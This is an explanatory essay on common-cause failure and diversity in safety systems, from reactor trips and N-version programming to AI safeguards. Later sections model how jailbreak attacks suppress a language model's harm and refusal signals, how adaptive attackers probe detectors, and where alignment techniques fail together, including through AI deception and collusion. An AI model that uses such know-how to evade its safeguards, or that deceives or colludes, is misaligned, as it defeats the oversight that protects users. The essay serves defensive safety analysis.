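Diversity means using channels that work in different ways, so that a defect in one design doesn't affect the other. It helps only if the cause of failure depends on the feature that differs. Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* gives the example of a tank with two level transmitters. If someone replaces the tank with a smaller one, both transmitters may have the wrong range, even if they use different sensing technologies and different people calibrated them, because both calibrations assumed the old tank's size. Separately written programs may also fail on the same inputs because those inputs are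 hard, even when the programs share no mistaken assumption.

Staggered testing reduces the time for which two channels can be broken without anyone noticing. Suppose that each of two channels develops hidden faults at a constant rate *λ* and that a technician tests it once in every interval *T*. The probability that a channel has a hidden fault grows roughly in proportion to the time since its last test. Averaged over time, the probability that both channels have faults of their own is as follows, first for tests on the same day and then for tests half an interval apart:

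$$
\frac{1}{T}\int_0^{T}(\lambda t)^2\,dt = \frac{(\lambda T)^2}{3},
\qquad
\frac{2}{T}\int_0^{T/2}\lambda t\cdot\lambda\Big(t+\frac{T}{2}\Big)dt = \frac{5(\lambda T)^2}{24}
$$

Staggering lowers the probability by 37.5% without any extra tests. It also halves the average time a shared fault stays hidden, if a technician who finds a fault in one channel immediately checks the other. Finally, it makes a technician less likely to repeat the same mistake on every channel, which matters because design and maintenance errors have been the main causes of common-cause failures in nuclear and aircraft systems.

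### When a protection layer counts as independent

Chemical plants usually have several layers of protection against an accident, such as an alarm, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve. Layer of protection analysis estimates how often an accident will happen despite them. The engineer multiplies the frequency of the event that could lead to the accident by each layer's probability of failing. This calculation is valid only if the layers are independent, so the method restricts what an engineer may count as a layer.

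Instrumentation Tools' *Protection Layers* lists the usual tests for a protection layer. It must be independent, designed for the specific risk, dependable enough to provide the risk reduction the engineer claims, and verifiable, so that someone can check that it works. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) explains that a layer must be independent of the other layers and also share no components with whatever failed at the start. The paper covers layers that are "almost" independent, with separate equipment except for a shared supply of air, electricity or cooling water, or a shared component in their instruments.

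If a tank's control system and shutdown system share a level sensor, they are not independent, because one sensor fault can both cause an overfill and prevent the shutdown system from stopping it. The control system normally keeps the tank from overfilling, and the shutdown system closes the inlet if the level gets too high. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the control system keeps filling the tank and the shutdown system leaves the inlet open.

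To see how much this can matter, suppose that the control system fails once in ten years and the shutdown system fails on one demand in a hundred. With separate sensors, the tank overflows 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years. Now suppose that they share a sensor that causes 30% of the control failures. Those failures always lead to an overflow, and the others do so one time in a hundred:

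$$
0.1\times(0.3\times 1 + 0.7\times 0.01) \approx 0.031 \text{ per year}
$$

The tank now overflows about once in 33 years, although every component is as reliable as before.

Control and shutdown systems can share parts in less obvious ways than a single sensor with two cables. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, counts everything that the control loop touches as part of that loop, including the taps and narrow tubes that connect a sensor to the process. It also warns against using one valve for both control and shutdown. A valve that is almost always fully open may seize in that position, or a technician may lock it open for a test, and then neither system can close it.

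IEC 61511, the process industries' standard for safety systems, also limits how much engineers can rely on the ordinary control system. According to a podcast on the standard by Kenexis, another consultancy, engineers may credit a protection in that system with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10, and may count the system at most twice in one accident scenario. A standby controller does not count as redundancy.

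These rules are deliberately conservative, and strict separation is not always the safest arrangement. A control system and a shutdown system that share several sensors can perform better than two systems with dedicated sensors, because each has more measurements. But the engineer can then no longer simply multiply the layers' failure probabilities and has to model the shared parts explicitly. Alijagic (2025) derives a way to decide how reliable each layer must be when shared components make joint failures too likely to ignore.

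### Voting between channels

A protection system can fail by missing a real emergency or by shutting the plant down unnecessarily, which is called a false trip. False trips are expensive, and stopping and restarting a plant carries its own risks. When a system has several channels, designers choose how many must agree before it acts. A "two out of three" system trips when at least two of its three channels signal a shutdown.

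Let each channel miss a real emergency with probability *Q* and raise a false alarm with probability *S* over some fixed period. If the channels are independent and both probabilities are small, the results are approximately:

| Voting rule | Missed trip | False trip |
|---|---|---|
| One out of two | *Q*² | 2*S* |
| Two out of two | 2*Q* | *S*² |
| Two out of three | 3*Q*² | 3*S*² |

A one-out-of-two system misses an emergency only if both channels fail, but either channel can cause a false trip. A two-out-of-two system reverses this. A two-out-of-three system performs well on both measures because a single faulty channel can neither block a needed trip nor cause a false one.

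The next table shows how shared causes change the comparison. With *Q* and *S* both set to 0.01, it compares independent channels with channels that have a beta factor of 0.1 for both types of failure.

| Voting rule | Missed trip, independent | Missed trip, *β* = 0.1 | False trip, independent | False trip, *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One out of two | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0199 | 0.0189 |
| Two out of two | 0.0199 | 0.0189 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
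| Two out of three | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |

If channels fail independently, a two-out-of-three rule misses about three times as many emergencies as a one-out-of-two rule. With a beta factor of 0.1, it misses only about 15% more, because shared causes account for most of the misses under both rules. It still produces far fewer false trips. Voting can't prevent the misses from shared causes, because when one cause disables all three channels, none can vote for a trip.

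Real calculations need more detail than this. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) develops general formulae for voting systems. These treat faults the equipment detects itself separately from faults that stay hidden until a test, and they include common-cause failures and the effect of testing all channels at the same time.

### How a reactor trip works

A reactor's emergency shutdown, or trip, system has several channels that are kept separate from one another, while the parts within each channel are tightly linked. In a typical pressurised water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. Each channel has sensors that measure quantities such as coolant pressure, and electronics that compare each reading with a fixed limit. If a reading is beyond its limit, the channel sends a signal that counts as a vote to trip. When enough channels vote to trip, the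 logic opens circuit breakers that cut the current to the magnets, and the rods fall into the core.

The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) summarises an older US standard that defines the protection system as everything from the sensors to the input terminals of the devices that act. The standard's protective function includes sensing the condition, processing the signal, and starting and completing the protective action. A channel that detects low pressure but never gets its signal to the breakers has therefore failed, much like a model that detects harm but answers anyway.

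The trip also fails towards shutdown. The magnets need current to hold the rods up, so a power cut drops them. Designers treat the signals the same way, so a cut wire or a failed power supply counts as a vote to trip. US design criteria require protection systems to fail into a safe state, or another state the designer has shown is acceptable, when they lose power or become disconnected. This fail-safe design turns many failures that would have caused missed trips into false alarms. Voting then keeps a false alarm in one channel from shutting down the plant.

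Other US design criteria keep the channels separate. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), its guidance for reviewing digital safety systems, quotes two of them. One requires the protection system to keep performing its function when events such as natural disasters, maintenance and accidents affect its redundant channels, and calls for diversity "to the extent practical". The other limits connections between the protection system and the ordinary control system. Each channel can therefore couple its sensor tightly to the breakers without relying on another channel's equipment.

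The channels are separate only until their votes are combined, and a shared weakness at that point can defeat all of them. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the protection system sent a trip signal, but both circuit breakers stayed closed. The mechanisms that should have opened them when the voltage was cut had stuck, and poor maintenance had affected both. Operators tripped the reactor by hand within half a minute, using a control that also activated a different opening mechanism in each breaker. The NRC later required automatic trips to use that second mechanism as well.

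Failing safe also requires a state that is safe without power. The running reactors at Fukushima did shut down, but removing their heat afterwards took electricity. In Unit 1, a fail-safe design made matters worse. The unit had an emergency condenser that could cool the reactor without pumps, and its valves were designed to close if a pipe broke. When the tsunami cut the control power, the loss triggered the same signal to close the valves, which stopped the cooling that the reactor needed.

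### Common-cause failure in digital protection systems

Digital equipment adds a new coupling factor because separate channels often run copies of the same software. Physically separating the channels does not protect against a programming error they all share. According to the NRC, redundant parts of a digital system may be vulnerable if they have identical requirements, designs or copies of software, or dependencies that nobody has identified. The usual testing can miss a defect that an unusual event later triggers in several channels at once, which can stop them from acting or make them act unnecessarily.

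NRC reviewers suppose that a shared defect has disabled the channels and ask whether the plant's remaining defences would prevent unacceptable harm. The NRC does not ask for a beta factor here because, in its view, traditional design analysis can't predict how likely such failures are, although other methods can address their effects. An NRC report contains a method for measuring how diverse a system is, but the guidance says that nobody has benchmarked the method and that it should not be the only justification for a design.

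Under a 1993 policy, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required a diverse backup whenever a shared failure could disable a safety function. Since a 2023 policy change, applicants may use risk estimates to argue that measures other than diversity are sufficient. A rule proposed in December 2025 would add a general requirement that designers address any common-cause failure that could degrade or defeat a safety function, but would let them choose the method. Evidence that a failure is very unlikely or would have minor consequences could count in a design's favour, but the NRC would also consider other factors.

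More changes followed in 2026. In March the NRC released a two-volume draft, *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2026). In July it proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules that would allow more risk-based alternatives to long-standing requirements, according to Power Magazine. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) describes a further proposal from November. That draft removes wording in existing guidance that had given some operators the impression that they needed prior approval to install digital reactor trip systems, even under a rule that permits certain plant changes without it. It also clarifies that the guidance on qualitative assessment is meant to address common-cause failure in software, so an operator would support such an upgrade with a reasoned case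 about the design instead of a calculated probability.

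## Why separately built safeguards fail on the same cases

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program to the same specification, to keep one bug from disabling every channel of a protection system. The programs, called versions, run side by side on the same inputs, and the system adopts the majority's output. A bug in one version then does no harm unless other versions fail on the same input. Early advocates expected such shared failures to be very rare because they thought separate teams would make different mistakes.

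### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this expectation. They had 27 students at a university in Virginia and one in California each write a program to the same specification without discussing it with the others. The program had to read simulated radar data, check fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same mistakes from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

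Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so on about 127. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs. A shared education does not explain the overlap, since all the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities.

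About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another because the surrounding algorithms differed, but the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a poor grasp of geometry, not to the specification, which had already been debugged through earlier use. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were very similar.

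Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment was not real N-version programming because it was a class assignment with little testing and no imposed development standards. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They had also kept their programmers apart by the same rules as the critics. They added that counting identical faults misses the point, because different mistakes in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input, and the critics had not tested for that. A later NASA project also found that failures were not independent.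 It involved 20 programs, used a development method close to the critics' own, and had one of the critics on its team.

The reply is convincing on independence, which was all that Knight and Leveson claimed to have tested. But all these experiments used students, so it is still unclear how far the result extends to large programs written by professionals.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Models from several companies wrote 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. The specification referred to the smallest circle that encloses three points, but the programs computed the circle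 that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using a different language or another company's model did not reliably prevent this mistake.

### Why difficult cases make versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that separately developed programs cannot be expected to fail independently, even if the teams have no influence on one another. They attributed this to some inputs being harder than others.

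Consider all the versions that teams might write to a specification, and let *θ(x)* be the share of them that fail on input *x*. This is the difficulty of *x*. If two teams work separately, their versions amount to two independent draws from that population, so the probability that both fail on *x* is *θ(x)*². The probability that both fail in use is the average of *θ(x)*² over the inputs that the system receives. By the definition of variance, this average has two parts:

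$$
P(\text{both fail}) = E\big[\theta(X)^2\big] = \big(E[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\theta(X)\big)
$$

Here *X* is a randomly chosen input and *E* denotes the average. The first term is the mean failure rate squared, which is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. So whenever difficulty varies, separately written versions fail together more often, on average, than independence predicts.

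The reason is that a failure carries information about the input. If one version has failed, the input is probably a hard one, and the other version is more likely to fail on it too:

$$
P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails}) = E[\theta(X)] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))}{E[\theta(X)]}
$$

Suppose that each case in the hardest tenth defeats half of all versions and the rest defeat none. The average version fails on 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of cases, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.05² = 0.0025 of them. They actually fail together on 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, ten times as many, and the difference of 0.0225 is the variance of the failure probability across cases. If one version has failed, the case must be in the hardest tenth, so the second fails with probability 0.5 instead of 0.05. An engineer who fitted a beta factor to this pair would get almost a half,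 even though the versions share only the cases they face.

The benefit of a third version depends on how the system combines them. If one working version is enough to keep the system safe, the third halves the failure rate to 1.25%, whereas it would cut the rate twentyfold if failures were independent. If the system follows the majority, three versions are no better than one. At least two of the three fail on half of the hard cases, so the system fails on 5% of all cases, the same rate as a single version. If the hard cases defeated 60% of versions, majority voting would be worse than using a single version, because the majority would usually be wrong on those cases.

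The effect can be large even when hard cases are rare and each causes only a few versions to fail. Eckhardt and Lee worked through an example in which versions fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000 and no input causes more than a tenth of them to fail. A designer who assumed independent failures would calculate that five versions are enough to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but in Eckhardt and Lee's model it takes seventeen.

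These results are averages over all the versions that might have been written. The failures of a particular pair may overlap much more or much less than the average, or not at all. The model cannot be used to predict the figure for a new system, because nobody knows how difficulty varies across its inputs. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between versions and cannot assume there is none.

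### Versions built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee treat both versions as products of one development process, so both find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by deliberately different methods, *A* and *B*, each with its own difficulty function. The probability that one version of each kind fails on the same input is

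$$
P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A(X)]\,E[\theta_B(X)] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X)\big)
$$

A covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. So two versions can, in principle, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the earlier example, suppose that method *B* also has a hard tenth of cases that defeat half of its versions. If it is the same tenth as for method *A*, a version of *A* and a version of *B* fail together on 0.025 of cases, as before. If the two tenths don't overlap, the versions never fail together, and the covariance is −0.0025. Independence requires an overlap of exactly 1% of all cases, the amount expected by chance, and there is no special reason to assume that amount over any other by default.

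There is little evidence that real methods reach the negative end of this scale. Littlewood and Miller estimated the correlation of difficulty from two sets of experimental data. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative in the other set, but the negative result came from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, and Littlewood and colleagues call the case rather contrived. They see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system.

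Using a second method also doesn't always help. If method *B* produces much less reliable versions than method *A*, a pair with one version from each can fail together more often than two versions built by method *A*, even though the mixed pair is more diverse.

### Several versions or one good one

Critics of software diversity argue that the money would do more good elsewhere. Each extra version costs nearly as much to write as the first. The designers also have to build a mechanism to compare the outputs, which can itself fail, and remove every ambiguity from the specification that might make two correct versions disagree. Airbus used diverse software in the A320's flight controls, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch errors in the requirements.

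In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha asked whether a project with limited time should produce three versions or put all its effort into one. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Sha concluded that one version was almost always the better choice. The post argues that N-version programming improves reliability too little to justify its cost.

Independence is also hard to prove. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish it at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require. Even for a modest target, such as 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, engineers must see about 46,000 demands in a row without a failure.

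Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that several versions of a program are more reliable than one good version and cheaper in the long run, especially where failures are expensive. Part of the argument is that debugging has diminishing returns. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to be found first, so each further improvement to a single program takes more testing and achieves less.

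Knight and Leveson's data support diversity to a degree. The average program failed on about 0.07% of inputs, while the average trio with majority voting failed on about 0.004%, a nineteenfold improvement. Correlated failures kept this well below the more than 600-fold improvement expected from independent programs with the same failure rates. Some trios, however, were less reliable than some single programs.

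Averages like this can overstate the benefit of voting, because a vote easily overrides one bad program. In the 2026 repetition, Ron and colleagues found that having programs vote in groups of three cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program had 10,469 failures, which account for more than half of the 387 average. The other 47 averaged about 173, so the gain for programs of ordinary quality was much smaller. The shared mistake about circles survived the vote whenever two of the three programs had made it.

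The evidence is also mixed on whether diversity becomes more or less valuable as the versions improve. Hatton's argument requires the advantage of voting to grow with better versions. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked this by removing the worst of Knight and Leveson's programs one at a time. The advantage first shrank from 19-fold to 7-fold, then grew to 92-fold after fifteen removals. In the NASA data, however, voting generally helped less under conditions where single programs were more reliable. Littlewood et al. concluded that neither diversity nor a single good version is always the better investment.

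*Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components* (Strigini, 2007) states that all the empirical evidence shows some gain from diversity. Critics mainly object that better testing or a simpler design might gain more for the same money, and few experiments have directly compared diversity with these alternatives.

### When an attacker chooses the cases

The models so far assume that inputs are not chosen to exploit the safeguards' weaknesses, but attackers look for those weaknesses. A common objection to redundancy in security is that anyone who can defeat one copy of a defence can defeat two. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) reply in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that the value of a second defence depends on the particular threats and on how much the two defences differ.

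They also defend applying probability to deliberate attacks. An attacker has incomplete knowledge of the system, and its owner does not know what the attacker will try or when an attempt will succeed, so the owner's uncertainty is much like uncertainty about accidental failures. However, an attacker who finds a hole may exploit it intensively until someone closes it, in which case the rate of successful attacks before the discovery is a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

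Suppose that, in the example with the hard tenth, an attacker learns to recognise the hard cases and sends nothing else. Each version now fails half of the time, and both fail together on 25% of cases instead of 2.5%. Yet the cases are all equally hard, so the variance of difficulty is zero and the versions fail independently. A low correlation between two safeguards' failures under attack is therefore reassuring only if the rate at which both fail is also low.

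The attacker can do even better against a particular pair of fixed programs. A program that fails on an input will fail on it again under the same conditions, so the attacker needs only one input that defeats both and can then reuse it. Diversity can make such inputs rarer and harder to find, which is why *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) includes the attacker's effort in its models.

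Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to pursue diversity. With separation, designers only isolate the defences from shared causes of failure. This achieves independence at best, and usually falls short because the defences still receive the same inputs. With forced diversity, designers require different components or algorithms, which could make the defences' failures negatively correlated, but only by chance. With tailored diversity, designers need to know what each defence is weak against so they can make every layer strongest against the threats most likely to get through the others. If a language model misses requests disguised as code, for example, designers would choose a second safeguard that recognises those requests well, even if another candidate had a better average score.

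## What the failure arithmetic says about coupled and separate designs

A small calculation illustrates which attacks coupling stops and which a separate harm detector stops. The numbers are made up because nobody has measured the actual probabilities.

### Three designs against the same attacks

Suppose a jailbreak attempt suppresses the harm signal with probability *h*, the refusal signal with probability *r*, and both with probability *b*. Each signal is either fully suppressed or works normally.

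An ordinary model needs both signals to refuse, so the attack succeeds if it suppresses either one. An ideally coupled model refuses as long as one signal survives, so the attack has to suppress both. The remaining design is an ordinary model with a detector that blocks the exchange whenever the harm signal is high. The detector stops attacks that suppress only the refusal signal, but an attack that suppresses the harm signal gets past the model and the detector together. The failure probabilities are

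$$
P_{\text{ordinary}} = h + r - b, \qquad P_{\text{ordinary + detector}} = h, \qquad P_{\text{coupled}} = b
$$

where subtracting *b* avoids counting the joint cases twice. With *h* = 0.3, *r* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.1, a hundred attempts turn out as follows:

| The attack suppresses | Attempts | Ordinary model | Ordinary model with harm detector | Ideally coupled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither signal | 40 | refuses | refuses | refuses |
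| Only the refusal signal | 30 | answers | detector blocks | refuses |
| Only the harm signal | 20 | answers | answers | refuses |
| Both signals | 10 | answers | answers | answers |
| **Harmful answers** | | **60** | **30** | **10** |

The ranking of the designs does not depend on these numbers. Since *b* can't be larger than *h* or *r*, the coupled model never does worse than the detector design, and the detector design never does worse than the ordinary model.

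Coupling outperforms the detector because of the 20 attempts that suppress only the harm signal. In those attempts, the coupled model has to refuse based on the refusal signal alone. A one-way link, in which recognising harm always triggers refusal, would not do this, so it would fail with probability *h*, as the detector design does.

It is unclear whether HARC achieves more than a one-way link. Rewriting attacks are a good test because, on Llama, they lower the harm signal but leave the refusal signal active. HARC nearly stopped these attacks, but it also raised the harm signal on those prompts, so better harm detection alone may explain the result. Plain refusal training, which involves no coupling, did slightly better against the attacks but produced many more false refusals.

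### What coupling leaves for a second safeguard

Suppose a developer adds the same harm detector to the coupled model. The detector misses 30 of the ordinary model's 60 failures but all 10 of the coupled model's, because the coupled model fails only when the attack has suppressed the signal the detector reads.

Coupling therefore lowers total failures but removes the second line of defence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI models that write, defend and test software, describes independence as "the resource that defence in depth spends". In the example, coupling is still worthwhile, since 10 failures are better than 30. The danger is that a developer who knows that the detector catches half of the ordinary model's failures may expect it to cut the coupled model's failures from 10 to 5, when it would catch none of them.

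The coupled model's remaining failures are also harder to notice, because no successful attack sets off the detector. With an ordinary model, the detector fires in 30 cases where the model would have complied, which warns the operator that refusal is failing.

Replacing the detector with a different classifier doesn't help if the new one uses the same signal. Similarly, *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that when AI models approve actions as a group, even different models can fail together if they all judge the same faulty evidence.

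A guard model that reads the text is a better candidate, but its benefit can shrink too. Suppose it misses 20% of the attacks that suppress one signal and 80% of those that suppress both, because a well-disguised request is hard for any reader to detect. On the ordinary model, it misses 10 of the 50 single suppressions and 8 of the 10 joint ones, or 18 of 60 failures. A developer who concluded that it misses 30% of attacks would expect the coupled model with this guard to fail 3 times in a hundred attempts, but it would actually fail 8 times. Developers therefore need to measure a second safeguard on the attacks that defeat the coupled model, because its catch rate on the ordinary model may be much higher.

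### When coupling loses

The ranking assumes that coupling leaves the probability of joint suppression at *b*. Let *b′* be that probability after coupling. The coupled model does worse than the ordinary model with a detector when

$$
b' > h
$$

In the example, joint suppression would have to more than triple, from 0.1 to above 0.3. Joint suppression always includes suppressing the harm signal, so *b′* can exceed the old *h* only if the harm signal has become easier to suppress or attackers have become better at suppressing it.

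Training could make the harm signal easier to suppress by merging it with the refusal signal. Suppose that, after training, a share *m* of the attacks that used to suppress one signal now suppress both. Then

$$
b' = b + m(h + r - 2b), \qquad m^{*} = \frac{h-b}{h+r-2b}
$$

where *m*\* is the share at which the coupled model and the detector design fail equally often. With the example's numbers it is 0.2/0.5, or 40%. If the signals merged completely, the coupled model would fail 60 times in a hundred, as often as the ordinary model, and a detector on the merged signal would catch none of those failures.

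HARC's measurements show some signs that the harm and refusal signals are merging. During the answer, the trained models' activations for plain harmful requests, persona attacks and rewriting attacks lie close to one diagonal line in a plot of harm against refusal, so either signal nearly predicts the other. In Qwen, the two response directions were already close before training, with a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, compared with 0.27 in Llama. However, two signals can rise together on harmful inputs and still respond differently to an attack. A direct test would lower one signal in the trained model and measure the other.

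A link that works only some of the time does less damage. Suppose that it fails to produce a refusal in a share *u* of the cases where the attack suppresses one signal. When the attack has suppressed only the refusal signal, the harm signal is still high and a detector can catch the request. The failure probabilities are

$$
P_{\text{alone}} = b + u(h+r-2b), \qquad P_{\text{with detector}} = b + u(h-b)
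$$

With *u* = 0.4, the model fails 30 times in a hundred without the detector and 18 times with it. With merged signals and *m* = 0.4, it fails 30 times with or without the detector. The model's attack success rate without the detector is the same in both cases, so to tell the two problems apart, a developer has to check whether the harm signal is still high on the attacks that succeed.

An adaptive attacker can also raise joint suppression. Suppressing one signal is enough against an ordinary model, so attackers have little reason to aim at both. Attackers who know about the coupling will aim at both, and *b′* might then pass 0.3.

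But if the attack on the coupled model is adaptive, a fair comparison needs a new value of *h*, because an attacker who knows about the detector will aim at the harm signal. Bosco and Srinivasan's adaptive attack showed how well that can work. If coupling leaves each signal as hard to suppress as before, the best attack on both signals can't succeed more often than the best attack on the harm signal alone. An adaptive attacker therefore reverses the ranking only if training has weakened the signals, or if the attacker knows more about the coupling than about the detector.

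Attackers may well know less about a detector, since a company can keep it secret and replace it without retraining the model. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) makes a similar argument about a misaligned AI system. A powerful enough system might break every safeguard at once, which would raise the correlation between their failures to 1, but not knowing which defences are in place would make this harder. Secrecy gives less protection against jailbreaks, because attackers can learn about a detector by sending requests and seeing which ones it blocks.

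### HARC's remaining failures

If the calculation is roughly right, coupling should stop attacks that suppress one signal but not those that suppress both. Requests disguised as code suppress both signals at the prompt in Llama, so they should make up a larger share of the failures after training. The table gives the score for code disguise as a percentage of the summed scores for all the attacks in each test. Chua and colleagues published the scores but not the percentages, which are calculated here.

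| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| **Four attacks** | | |
| Untouched model | 20% | 16% |
| Refusal training | 72% | 49% |
| HARC | 78% | 64% |
| **Three attacks, without nested fiction** | | |
| Untouched model | 24% | 22% |
| Refusal text and preservation term | 56% | 41% |
| The same with coupling (HARC) | 81% | 65% |

The share rises as expected. On Llama, HARC reduced the summed score of the other three attacks by 94%, but the score for code disguise by only 17%. On Qwen, the reductions were 91% and 18%. The share also rises on the larger models, from 28% to 95% on Llama-3.1-70B and from 30% to 74% on Qwen-2.5-72B.

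Factors other than coupling can also raise the share. Plain refusal training pushed it to 72% on Llama, probably because its training data also contained no requests disguised as code. The comparison on three attacks better isolates the effect of the coupling terms, which raised the share from 56% to 81% on Llama and from 41% to 65% on Qwen.

The coupling terms made code disguise less successful, lowering its score from 0.390 to 0.290 on Llama and from 0.490 to 0.340 on Qwen. Its share grew because the other scores fell more. So these results give no sign that joint suppression has risen, let alone passed the break-even point, at least for attacks not optimised against HARC.

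A rough comparison with a harm detector also favours HARC. On Llama, rewriting attacks and code disguise both lower the harm signal at the prompt. If a detector that read only the prompt missed every successful attack of these two kinds, the attacks' average score would stay at 0.410. HARC lowered it to 0.175. A detector that also read the answer might do better, since the harm signal returns while the model answers a rewritten request.

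The calculation matches the data only loosely. The scores are average grades, so they can't be used directly as *h*, *r* and *b*. In Qwen, persona and rewriting prompts succeeded even though both signals were moderate to high, which should be impossible under the calculation.

### Tight links inside a channel, separation between channels

Reactor designers connect each sensor tightly to the breakers in its own channel and keep the channels separate. In a language model, the harm signal corresponds to the sensor and the refusal signal to the breaker, so together they form one channel. The reactor rule therefore supports coupling them. But a detector that reads the harm signal adds another breaker to the same sensor, so under this rule it does not count as a second channel.

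US rules on backup power for nuclear plants show what a second channel requires. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires an alternate power source to have "minimum potential for common mode failure" with the outside supply or the plant's emergency supply. The source must also be connectable to those systems but not normally connected. A harm detector would fail a comparable test because it always depends on the protected model's activations.

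*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* provides some evidence for keeping channels separate. It compares safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One safeguard is a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text. The others are language models acting as judges. To express how much protection a combination provides, the paper computes

$$
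n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}
$$

where *P*<sub>joint</sub> is the share of harmful actions that every safeguard misses and *g* is the geometric mean of their individual miss rates. For two safeguards, *n* is 2 if their failures are independent. If they fail on exactly the same cases, it is 1.

The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. 1.3% of the actions got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. With two judges that each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, compared with an expected 1.1%. When actions sent to a human reviewer were counted as misses, the rules and one judge were equivalent to 1.86 to 2.09 independent layers, and two judges to only 1.22 to 1.44.

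The rules had an advantage because their developers had tuned or patched them on two of the three collections of test actions. On the third, where the safeguards missed far more, pairs that included the rules fell only about midway between independence and complete overlap. The paper also warns that a value near 2 doesn't protect against an attacker who aims at the cases both safeguards miss. The results support separating channels under ordinary conditions, but they don't test whether the parts within a channel should be tightly linked. For language models, the evidence for tight linking within a channel comes mainly from HARC's results.

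### Whether alignment techniques share failure modes

Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to seven techniques for making AI systems safe. Three train a model on feedback from human raters (RLHF), another AI (RLAIF), or a weaker supervisor (weak-to-strong generalisation). In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activations, and Dung and Mai count Circuit Breakers as an example. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a human splits hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can solve, then trains a stronger system on the results.

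For each technique, they judged whether seven conditions could make it fail. "Yes" in the table means that they consider the technique vulnerable.

| | Cost too high | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Broad misbehaviour from narrow training | Judging as hard as doing | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
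| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three feedback techniques share five failure modes, so combining them would add little protection under those conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation, and Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. Dung and Mai would often prefer a less reliable technique that fails under different conditions to a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others.

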